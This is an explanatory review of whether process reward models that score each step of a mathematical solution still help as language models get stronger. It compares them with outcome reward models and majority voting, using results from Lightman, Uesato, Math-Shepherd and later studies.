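# Whether process reward models help less as language models get stronger

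## Process reward models and the methods they are compared with

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a worked solution, usually to a mathematics problem. Researchers call the language model that writes the solution the policy model, or just the policy. A PRM can be used during the policy's training to reward good steps, or after training to choose among several solutions the policy has written to the same problem. PRMs are one kind of verifier, a term for any model that judges solutions or steps.

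Process reward models (PRMs) became prominent when *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported that a PRM beat both a verifier that scores whole solutions and majority voting on competition mathematics. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and researchers disagree about whether PRMs are still as useful.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Is PRM Necessary?* that a PRM may not be essential for complex reasoning. They are referring to reasoning models, which are language models that learn through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to write a long chain of thought before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 is one, and its developers trained it without a PRM. A claim that goes a little further than Feng and colleagues do is that step-level checking helps mainly weaker models, or only under narrow conditions.

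On the other side, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls PRMs "a central component of test-time scaling", the practice of spending more computation on each question to get a better answer. The paper uses that line to introduce a new method for training PRMs, so it is better evidence of how the field views PRMs than of how well they work. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), which also presents a new PRM, considers PRMs most promising in hard domains such as mathematical and scientific reasoning. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes a more substantial argument, that a policy can reach the right answer through a wrong step, which checking only the final answer cannot detect. If that keeps happening as problems get harder, judging individual steps will remain useful however strong the policy is.

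### What a step is, and where its label comes from

The definition of a step is a convention. Lightman and colleagues trained their policy to write one step per line. Many others split solutions at double line breaks, but Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions break after every half-finished thought while others put several inferences into one long paragraph. They therefore removed all the line breaks and had a language model put them back at sensible places. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes other schemes, including fixed markers such as "Step 1" and boundaries where the policy was unsure what to write next. None of these is the natural unit of reasoning, and scoring paragraphs is a somewhat different task for a PRM that learned from one-line steps.

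Training a PRM requires many solutions with a label on every step, and the direct way to get these labels is to pay people. Lightman and colleagues' labellers marked each step positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, for instance technically valid but a poor idea). They stopped at the first negative, such as a line in one sample solution that divides 91 by 3 and gets 31. Stopping there saves money and avoids having to judge later steps, which may follow from a false premise and so be neither clearly correct nor clearly incorrect. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the solutions are wrong ones that an earlier version of the PRM had rated highly, because these were the most useful for training it.

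The PRM is a language model trained to predict the label at the end of each step. The label yᵢ is 1 if step i is good and 0 if it is bad, and rᵢ is the PRM's score for that step. Training increases the sum over steps of yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ), which is larger when good steps get high scores and bad steps get low ones.

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) scores steps without them. It cuts a solution off after the step being scored, has a language model called the "completer" finish it several times, and counts how many completions reach the known right answer. The soft estimate is the fraction that do. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two of three completions are right, so the step gets 2/3, or about 0.67. The hard estimate is 1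 if any completion is right and 0 if none is, so the same step would get a 1.

This takes a lot of sampling. Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step, so a sixteen-step solution would need 128. Luo and colleagues reduced this number by using binary search to find the first error instead of testing every step. They sampled completions from the midpoint. If at least one succeeded, they assumed the first half was sound and searched the second half; if all failed, they searched the first half. Sixteen steps then need four rounds of completions rather than sixteen.

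A label from completions doesn't mean the same thing as a human label, though. Pan and colleagues distinguish correctness, which is about whether the existing steps are right, from the completion estimate, which predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer. The two can disagree because the estimate depends partly on the completer. A wrong step can get a good label if the completer recovers from it or reaches the right answer by luck. A valid step in a very hard problem gets a 0 if the completer is too weak to finish the solution.

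Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, still call reliable step labels a central bottleneck. They propose taking labels from inside a mixture-of-experts model, a language model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. They turn the routing pattern into a confidence score for each step, then train a separate PRM to predict the score. This needs neither human labellers nor completions.

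### Outcome reward models, and two kinds of PRM

The outcome reward model (ORM) predates the PRM. Developers train it only on whether final answers were right, and it returns one score for the whole solution. Labeling takes almost no effort wherever an answer key exists, because developers can sample solutions from the policy, compare the answers with the key, and mark each solution right or wrong. However, this method also marks a solution right when faulty reasoning reaches the correct answer by luck.

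According to Lightman and colleagues, step labels add no information when a solution is correct, because step labels and outcome labels both indicate that every step is correct. When a solution is incorrect, the outcome label indicates only that there is a mistake somewhere, so the outcome reward model (ORM) has to learn from many examples where mistakes tend to occur. The process reward model (PRM) is trained on step labels, which also show where the mistake is.

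The distinction between process reward models (PRMs) and outcome reward models (ORMs) is not always clear. Completion-based labels are attached to steps, but they also depend on final answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* goes further and trains a verifier to label steps like a PRM using only the outcome supervision of an ORM. The verifier writes out its thoughts, a label for every step and a verdict on the whole solution, and is rewarded only for the final verdict.

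PRMs also differ in how they produce a score. A discriminative PRM takes in the problem and the solution so far and directly outputs a number, such as 0.95. A generative PRM, as Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) define it in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, first writes a critique of the step and then uses it to judge the step. *GenPRM* (2025) adds program code to the critique, runs the code, and takes the result into account, which helps when the step is a calculation. Writing a critique takes much more computation than outputting only a score, but it gives the user something to read. The user can also make the judgment more reliable by sampling several critiques and combining their verdicts.

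Papers differ on which models they call generative. Pan and colleagues count a model as generative if it expresses its score as the probability of a word such as "yes", even when it writes no critique. It is more useful to distinguish models that write out their checking from those that don't, because the two kinds use different amounts of compute and judge in different ways.

### From step scores to a chosen answer

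Ranking whole solutions with a PRM requires combining each solution's step scores into one score. Suppose a PRM gives the three steps of a solution 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, which gives 0.38, and they read the product as the probability that every step is correct. Wang and colleagues take the minimum, 0.40, on the principle that a solution is as good as its worst step. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, use the last step's score, which is also 0.40.

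The three scores agree only because the weak step comes last. If it came in the middle, so that the step scores were 0.99, 0.40, 0.95, the product and the minimum would stay the same, but the last-step score would rise to 0.95. Whether that score is reasonable depends on the labels used to train the PRM. If the step scores estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, a solution that contains an error but later corrects it may deserve 0.95. If they are meant to measure correctness, the error should lower the solution's score, and a PRM whose training labels stopped at the first error was not trained to score the steps after one.

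Multiplying the step scores penalises longer solutions. Five steps scored at 0.95 each give a product of 0.77, while twenty such steps give 0.36, even though no single step is more doubtful.

Once each solution has a single score, there are several ways to choose a final answer. In an invented example, a policy writes eight solutions to the problem "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, the correct answer is (3+1)(2+1)(1+1) = 24. Four solutions multiply the exponents without first adding one to each, and get 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Three get 24. The last one reaches 24 but then wrongly excludes 1 and 360 and reports 22. The PRM gives low scores to the four solutions that answer 6, but a high score to the fluent solution that answers 22.

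| Final answer | PRM scores of the solutions | Votes | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.65 |
| 22 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Majority voting returns the most common final answer, which is 6 in this example, without using the PRM. It is the natural baseline because it needs no verifier. A PRM that can't beat it adds work without improving the result. Majority voting needs final answers that can be compared, so there is no obvious way to apply it to written proofs.

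Best-of-N samples N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Here N is 8, and the method returns 22. A single overrated solution can make it return a wrong answer.

Weighted voting adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. The total for an answer a is W(a) = Σ rᵢ, where rᵢ is now the score of solution i and the sum runs over the solutions that end in a. The three decent solutions have a higher total than either the four poor ones or the single impressive one, so the method returns 24.

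Weighted voting gives the correct answer here only because of the particular scores in this example. If the lone solution had been correct, only best-of-N would have selected it. Weighted voting would have returned 6 if the PRM had scored all eight solutions equally, because weighted voting with equal weights is majority voting. Either method can also use scores from an ORM, so researchers compare the two kinds of verifier fairly by using the same method with each.

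Method names vary between papers. Wang and colleagues call majority voting "self-consistency", and Snell and colleagues call weighted voting "best-of-N weighted", so curves labelled "best-of-N" in two papers may not show the same method.

All of these methods work on complete solutions. Beam search uses the PRM earlier, while the solutions are still being written. The policy writes, say, sixteen candidate first steps, and the PRM scores them. Only the best four are kept. The policy then writes four possible next steps for each of those, giving sixteen new candidates, and the process repeats until the solutions are finished. In Snell and colleagues' version, weighted voting then picks the answer from the remaining solutions. Beam search depends on the PRM much more than best-of-N does, because a low score at step two removes a line of reasoning before its outcome is known.

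### The benchmarks

Papers in this literature often use the following test sets. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems that take a few steps each. MATH is harder, with high-school competition problems of varying difficulty. MATH-500 is a random sample of 500 problems from the MATH test set, which Lightman and colleagues kept for testing when they moved the other 4,500 into their training data. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students in the United States. Papers on reasoning models usually give the year, as in AIME24 and AIME25. On all four test sets, a policy scores a point when its final answer is right.

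ProcessBench tests the verifier instead. Each of its 3,400 cases is a problem with a step-by-step solution, and the verifier must identify the earliest wrong step or indicate that there is none. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two Olympiad-level collections, and the solutions come from twelve open models of the Qwen and Llama families. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics located the errors, and Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, kept a case only if three annotators out of at most five agreed on it. They dropped about 30% of the solutions, so the benchmark over-represents errors that experts can agree on.

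ProcessBench's main metric is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on solutions that contain an error and its accuracy on solutions that don't. A verifier that accepts every solution gets 100% on those without errors, 0% on those with errors, and an F1 of zero.

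## What it means for the advantage to shrink

A PRM's advantage is the accuracy of PRM selection minus the accuracy of some baseline at the same number of samples. The claim that this advantage shrinks as policies get stronger has several versions, and a result can support one and contradict another. The versions differ in the choice of baseline, the way the difference is measured and the meaning of "stronger".

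### The choice of baseline

The simplest baseline is a single sample from the policy, whose accuracy researchers call pass@1. Majority voting is harder to beat. A third baseline, an outcome reward model (ORM) choosing among the same solutions, isolates the effect of step labels.

An experiment by Feng and colleagues shows how much the choice of baseline matters. They ran QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen team, on the thirty problems of AIME25. With one sample per problem, it solved 20. With 64 samples, best-of-N using a 72-billion-parameter PRM solved 23, and so did majority voting. The PRM's advantage was ten percentage points over one sample and zero over voting. Reporting only the ten points would credit the PRM with a gain that voting achieves without one.

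A PRM's advantage over voting can shrink even as PRM selection becomes more accurate, if voting improves more. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) explains that voting works well when the policy gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, while best-of-N works well when the reward model is accurate. A stronger policy favours the right answer on more problems, so voting improves without any change to the verifier.

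A PRM's advantage over an ORM could disappear while both verifiers still beat voting. Verification would then still help, but step labels would no longer add anything.

### Points, errors and headroom

Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is correct. If each sample has a 2% chance of solving a problem, 64 samples have a 73% chance of including a correct one, since 1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73. A selector that always picked a correct sample when there was one would score pass@N. Headroom is pass@N minus the baseline's accuracy, the most that any method of choosing among those samples can add.

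Write B for the baseline's accuracy, A for the accuracy of PRM selection and P for pass@N. There are three natural ways to measure the advantage:

- Points gained: A − B
- Share of remaining errors removed: (A − B) / (1 − B)
- Share of headroom captured: (A − B) / (P − B)

The following invented example applies them to a weak and a strong policy, with majority voting as the baseline.

| | Weak policy | Strong policy |
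|---|---|---|
| Majority voting (B) | 50% | 90% |
| PRM selection (A) | 60% | 92% |
| pass@N (P) | 80% | 96% |
| Headroom | 30 points | 6 points |
| Points gained | 10 | 2 |
| Share of remaining errors removed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of headroom captured | 33% | 33% |

The gain in points falls by four fifths, but the PRM removes one error in five and captures a third of the headroom with both the weak and the strong policy. The gain equals the headroom multiplied by the share captured, so it fell only because the headroom shrank. If the strong policy's pass@N were 93% instead of 96%, the same two-point gain would be two thirds of the headroom. The PRM would then capture a larger share of the headroom with the strong policy than with the weak one, while still adding far fewer points.

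The share captured is a net figure, because a selector can replace right answers with wrong ones as well as wrong answers with right ones. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) counts the two separately, with one sample as the baseline and five to choose from. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a language model acting as selector chose a right program in 199 of the 339 cases in which the first program was wrong and another was right, but chose a wrong one in 98 of the 2,089 cases in which the first was right. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the selector corrected 5 wrong answers and replaced 15 right ones with wrong ones, so accuracy fell. Hu's selectors were not PRMs, but a PRM's gains and losses can be counted the same way.

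Spoiling right answers matters especially for strong policies, which have more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to rescue. Suppose a PRM rescues 11 of every 30 problems where voting is wrong but a correct solution exists, and spoils 2% of the problems that voting gets right. For the weak policy in the table, the PRM adds 11 points and loses 1, for a gain of 10. For the strong policy, it adds 2.2 points and loses 1.8, for a gain of 0.4. The share of headroom captured drops from 33% to 7%, even though the PRM's two rates haven't changed. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that the PRM has become worse at judging solutions.

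Headroom figures also depend on the number of samples, N. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses verifiers that accept or reject each solution, and bounds the damage from false acceptances at N times their average rate. At a rate of 0.5%, that is at most 2 points for four samples but as much as 32 for sixty-four. With few samples, accuracy is almost what it would be if the verifier made no false acceptances, but with many it reaches a ceiling. Comparing the share of headroom captured by one policy at N = 4 with another's at N = 64 would therefore mix the effect of the number of samples with the effect of the policy's strength.

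The measured headroom can also include lucky guesses, which a careful step checker should reject. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that on problems with numerical answers, enough samples may eventually produce every right answer by chance.

Papers also use the term "generation-verification gap" differently. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), it means pass@N minus the accuracy after selection, which is the share of problems where a correct answer was sampled but not selected. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the gap is positive when selected answers are more accurate than single samples. A better verifier therefore narrows the first gap but widens the second.

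### What "stronger" can mean

Some studies vary the number of parameters. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 policies from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and concluded that large policies don't need a verifier to select each step. They were comparing step-by-step search with best-of-N, and their best-of-N still used PRM scores, so the conclusion doesn't show that large policies don't need a PRM.

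An older experiment, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), held the reward model fixed while changing the policy's size. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy did not exploit the reward model's flaws more than the smaller one did, which suggests that it had less to gain. The experiment covered only two policy sizes, and the reward model predicted preferences between whole responses instead of checking steps.

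Other studies rank policies by pass@1 on the test in question. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Variation in Verification*, using GPT-4o as a fixed verifier of whole solutions, and found the largest gains over one sample for weak-to-medium policies. If a policy never produces a right answer, the verifier has none to select, so any decline in the advantage must start above the lowest level of ability.

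"Stronger" can also mean that the policy is a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training and found that pass@1 rose while pass@N at large N fell. Both changes shrink the headroom over one sample. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 samples.

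Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, proposes a mechanism for this. Training samples a small group of solutions to each problem and reinforces the correct ones. If each sample has a 1% chance of being correct, a group of eight will contain no correct solution 92% of the time. Meanwhile, updates from other problems make the model's output less varied, so it can stop producing the rare correct solution before training has reinforced it. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) uses an idealised model of training to argue that every gain in pass@1 comes with such a loss.

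Researchers disagree about how much real reasoning ability disappears. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only when both the reasoning and the answer are right. By that measure, the trained model does better than its base model. Yet when Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to AIME24 problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can widen the range of problems the model solves. A distilled policy can have a higher pass@1 without the loss of headroom that reinforcement learning seems to cause.

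### What a fair comparison holds fixed

When the policy improves, the PRM may or may not improve with it. Liu and colleagues distinguish an on-policy PRM, trained on solutions from the policy it will judge, from an offline PRM, trained on another policy's solutions. On-policy PRMs score more accurately, but training one for every policy takes a lot of compute. If the PRM stays fixed, a falling advantage shows that this PRM is less useful for newer policies. To learn whether checking steps is less useful, researchers would have to improve the PRM along with the policy, so one experiment rarely answers both questions.

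The advantage also depends on how hard the problems are for the policy. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had a pass@1 above 80% on 76.2% of the problems in MATH-500. No verifier could raise its accuracy on those problems by much. Snell and colleagues had sorted problems into fifths by the policy's own accuracy, but for a policy this strong, even the middle fifth would contain only problems it usually solves. Liu and colleagues therefore used fixed thresholds, calling a problem easy if pass@1 was above 50%, medium from 10% to 50%, and hard below 10%.

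Giving the strong policy harder problems restores some headroom, but Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers reject more correct solutions when problems are hard. An experiment that tests a weak policy on school mathematics and a strong one on Olympiad problems could therefore show a shrinking advantage even if the policy's strength had no effect. A better design tests both policies on both sets of problems. Results on the same problems show what a user of that benchmark would gain, and results at matched pass@1 show whether anything besides headroom has changed.

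### The argument for shrinkage

The case that PRMs help less as policies improve rests on four premises. Any one of them could be true without the others and could produce a decline by itself.

One premise is that headroom falls as policies get stronger, because a strong policy's baseline accuracy is close to its pass@N. This would be refuted if headroom stayed level or grew from weaker to stronger policies on the same problems at the same N. Hu reports a small counterexample on GPQA-Diamond, where headroom over one sample was 3.03 points for a 35-billion-parameter model and only 0.67 for a weaker 9-billion-parameter one. The weaker model gave the same answer all five times on 94% of questions, against 88% for the stronger, so there was less to choose from. This is one pair of models on multiple-choice questions, but it shows that headroom doesn't always fall as policies get stronger. QwQ-32B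 also still had headroom on AIME25, where at least one of its 64 samples was right on 28 of the 30 problems, five more than voting solved.

The remaining errors may also be harder to detect, because a strong policy's mistakes appear within fluent and consistent reasoning. This would be false if the same verifier rejected wrong solutions from strong and weak policies at the same rate on the same problems.

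The advantage may also shrink because PRMs were trained on solutions from older, weaker policies. One could test this by training a new PRM on the strong policy's own solutions. If the new PRM added no more than the old one, this explanation would be refuted. If it restored the advantage, the premise that PRMs help less as models get stronger would still hold, but developers could fix the decline by retraining their PRMs.

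The last premise is that strong policies already check their own work, so an external PRM repeats what they have done. A good test is to compare two equally accurate policies, one that rechecks its steps before answering and one that does not. If a PRM helped the self-checking policy as much as the other, self-checking would not be making the PRM redundant.

These explanations affect the three measures differently. Falling headroom reduces the points gained, but the share captured can stay the same. Harder-to-detect errors and outdated PRMs lower the share captured even when plenty of headroom remains. Self-checking can reduce both headroom and the share captured, because it raises the baseline and the remaining errors are ones the policy failed to notice. If a paper reports only points gained, readers can't tell which explanation applies.

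### A smaller benefit, no benefit, and better checkers

The strong policy's two-point gain in the example is smaller than a ten-point gain, but it still removes one error in five. It may not justify the cost of running a PRM. AIME25 has thirty problems, each worth 3.3 points, so a real two-point gain could easily fail to show up. A tie with majority voting on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the PRM adds nothing.

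The external PRM's failure to beat voting is evidence about today's PRMs, but it can't show that step-level judgement had nothing to add, because QwQ-32B itself was a better judge of steps. When Feng and colleagues tested both models on ProcessBench, QwQ-32B reached an average F1 of 83.7 and the PRM 78.3. When QwQ-32B scored its own 64 solutions to each AIME25 problem, best-of-N solved 24 problems, compared with 23 using the PRM's scores, though a difference of one problem is weak evidence.

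A perfect step checker would recognise every sound solution among the samples, so it would keep improving selection until voting succeeded on every problem for which the policy had produced a sound solution. The premises about hard-to-detect errors and out-of-date PRMs concern how far real checkers fall short of a perfect one.

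## The first comparisons on school and competition mathematics

Three studies from 2022 and 2023 compared PRMs with ORMs and majority voting on the same sets of solutions. In 2022, step labels added almost nothing to outcome labels on grade-school problems. In 2023, with a stronger policy, they added almost six percentage points on competition problems. This increase seems to be evidence against the idea that PRMs help less as models get stronger, but the policy wasn't the only thing that changed between the studies, and the PRM's advantage over majority voting hardly changed.

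### Grade-school problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first of these comparisons in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using GSM8K. They fine-tuned (further trained) a 70-billion-parameter language model on the dataset's worked solutions. They then had the model write 96 solutions to each test problem and chose the answer by weighted voting.

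The ORM learned from 96 solutions per training problem. The PRM had far less data because people had to find the first major mistake in each solution by hand. They produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. With so few labels, Uesato and colleagues made the PRM by slightly adjusting the finished ORM instead of training from scratch, so a large difference between the two was unlikely from the start.

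| Selection method | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The PRM's advantage was 8.2 points over voting but only 0.7 over the ORM, or about nine of the 1,319 test problems.

The last column shows what Uesato and colleagues call the trace error rate. For each method, human raters checked 200 solutions with right answers for wrong steps. One solution, from another policy in the study, correctly finds that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, but only after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The raters often disagreed. The ORM's rate was 8.3% if one rater's objection was enough and 0.6% if both had to object, compared with 6.5% and 0.5% for the PRM, so there is no clear difference between the two on reasoning either.

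Checking steps helped a great deal on GSM8K, but human step labels added little. The ORM seems to have learned to check steps without them. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the final answer internally. If they are right, the PRM and the ORM performed about equally for reasons that have little to do with how strong the policy was. They warn that the ORM's behaviour may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

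### Competition problems

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used a harder test and a stronger model. Their policy was the base version of GPT-4, which had been trained only to predict text, with some further training on mathematical writing. They built the ORM and the PRM from the same base model, so the verifiers were about as capable as the policy. The policy generated 1,860 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, and each verifier selected one by best-of-N.

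Lightman and colleagues report that the PRM's choices were right on 78.2% of the 500 problems (391), the ORM's on 72.4% (362), and majority voting's on 69.6% (348).

| Baseline | Points gained by the PRM | Share of the baseline's errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 8.6 | 28% |
| ORM | 5.8 | 21% |

The paper doesn't report pass@1860, so the share of headroom the PRM captured can only be bounded. Pass@1860 can't exceed 100%, so the headroom over voting was at most 30.4 points, and the PRM captured at least 28% of it.

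The PRM already had an advantage over voting in 2022, when it gained 8.2 points on GSM8K. Its gain on MATH-500 in 2023 was similar, at 8.6 points, but the share of voting's errors that it removed fell from 37% to 28%. The PRM's advantage over the ORM, however, grew between the two comparisons.

The PRM led both other methods at every N that Lightman and colleagues plotted, and its lead widened as N rose. Some widening is inevitable, since all three methods tie when there is only one solution to choose from. But the lead kept growing with hundreds of samples, which suggests that the PRM could find rare correct solutions. For example, one problem was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The policy gets the answer, −√3, in only about 0.1% of attempts, so majority voting has almost no chance of choosing it, but the PRM ranked a correct solution first.

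Lightman and colleagues picked that example to show the PRM at its best, but they also give some failures. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The policy counted 5 favourable outcomes out of 30 and answered 1/6, and the PRM missed the mistake. There are 10 favourable outcomes, because Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him, so the correct answer is 1/3.

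Lightman and colleagues also sorted the problems into fifths by how often the policy solved them. The PRM beat the ORM in every fifth. On the easiest problems, the ORM got slightly worse as N increased, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it could score too highly, while the PRM held steady. This is mild evidence against the idea that PRMs help less as policies get stronger, if a stronger policy would solve most problems as often as GPT-4 solved the easiest ones. But it only covers the PRM's advantage over the ORM, and it comes from varying the problems while keeping the policy fixed.

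### Fresh exam questions

MATH problems circulate online, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them during training. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on exams that came out after OpenAI had assembled the training data. The Advanced Placement (AP) exams cover first-year university material for American high-school students, and the AMC 10 and 12 are the contests that lead to the AIME. They used 100 solutions per question. (They give the total as 224 questions, but their counts for the separate exams add up to 234.)

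| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | Gain over voting | Gain over ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% | 6.7 | 17.8 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% | 20.4 | 4.1 |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% | 11.6 | 9.1 |

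The ORM did worse than voting on all three AP exams, so the PRM's lead over the ORM there is due in large part to the ORM's poor performance. On the AMC questions, both verifiers easily beat voting, and the PRM scored only four points higher than the ORM.

The better voting does on an exam, the fewer points the PRM adds, from 20.4 on the AMC down to 4.5 on AP Physics. But the share of voting's errors that the PRM removes barely changes. It is 30% on the AMC, 29% in chemistry, 34% in calculus and 25% in physics, and it was 28% on MATH-500. The exams are small, so these percentages are rough, but they resemble the invented example of the weak and strong policies, where the points gained fell but the share of errors removed didn't. Here the questions get easier while the policy stays the same, so these results are only an analogy for what happens when the policy improves.

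### Separating step labels from other differences

The large ORM and PRM differed in more than the kind of label they learned from. Lightman and colleagues trained the ORM on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. This set was about ten times larger than PRM800K and shared no solutions with it. They built most of PRM800K by active learning, deliberately choosing convincing wrong solutions, so only 14% of its solutions end in a correct answer. The ORM's labels also included false positives, which are solutions marked correct because they reached the right answer despite faulty reasoning. Any of these differences might explain part of the 5.8-point gap.

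Removing them with human labels would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM as a labeller for smaller models. These resembled GPT-4 in design but had about 200 times less compute in pretraining. A small policy wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and verifiers learned from exactly the same solutions with three kinds of label:

- Step labels from the large PRM, up to the first error.
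- One label per solution from the large PRM, which counted a solution as correct only if it found no wrong step.
- One label per solution from checking the final answer.

Comparing the first kind of label with the second shows how much it helps to know where the error is, and comparing the second with the third shows how much harm false positives do. In best-of-500 selection, step labels gave the best results at every amount of training data, and the large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions were better training labels than answer checking. Lightman and colleagues consider the whole-solution verdicts the more relevant baseline because they think false positives are a bigger problem on MATH than elsewhere.

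In a separate run, they estimated that active learning made step labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient. Some of the large PRM's lead may therefore have come from the choice of solutions to label. But in the small-scale experiment, step labels beat outcome labels without active learning.

The experiments can't show whether the PRM helped the weaker or the stronger policy more, because other things differed between the two scales. The verifiers changed size along with the policy, and the small-scale comparison has no majority-voting baseline. People labelled the steps at the large scale, while at the small scale a model did. That model was far more capable than the small models being trained, and no such labeller is available for the strongest policy of the day. The results do show that step labels can beat outcome labels both for GPT-4 and for a much weaker policy.

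### Several policies with automatic labels

Wang and colleagues tested their completion-trained PRM, Math-Shepherd, on open models of several sizes. They fine-tuned each model on MetaMATH, a large set of rewritten mathematics problems with solutions, then sampled 256 solutions per test problem and used best-of-N for both verifiers.

| Policy | Test | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | Gain over voting | Gain over ORM |
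|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 83.9% | 86.2% | 87.1% | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Llemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 35.1% | 36.4% | 37.3% | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Llemma-34B | MATH-500 | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH-500 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
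| LLaMA2-70B | MATH-500 | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 5.1 | 4.1 |

The PRM came first in every row, but its gains don't consistently rise or fall with policy size. Part of the reason is that Mistral-7B had a 7-billion-parameter verifier, while the three larger policies shared a 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K and a 34-billion-parameter one on MATH-500.

Among those three policies, the one that scored lowest under voting gained the most from the PRM on each test (Llemma-34B on GSM8K and LLaMA2-70B on MATH-500). This fits the idea that PRMs help less as policies get stronger, but the evidence is weak. The other two policies are nearly tied on each test, the three models come from different families, and a policy whose voting score is low by chance will show a larger gain. Later experiments that vary only the policy provide better evidence.

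The verifier's size had a clearer effect. Wang and colleagues found that a large verifier helped a small policy a lot, while a small verifier scoring a large policy's solutions did worse than voting. When the verifier and policy were the same size, the PRM beat both voting and the ORM at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

They also compared their automatic labels with PRM800K's human labels for selecting among LLaMA2-70B's solutions to MATH problems, and the automatic labels did better. The automatic dataset was four times as large, which may be enough to explain the result. But they point out that the human labels were for GPT-4's solutions, which look different from LLaMA2-70B's. If that difference contributed, a PRM trained on a stronger model's solutions can still suit a policy badly.

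### Whether the advantage grew from 2022 to 2023

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Uesato and colleagues' 2022 result mainly to the amount of step labelling. They had about 80 times as many step labels. In their small-scale experiment, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and more step labels did better.

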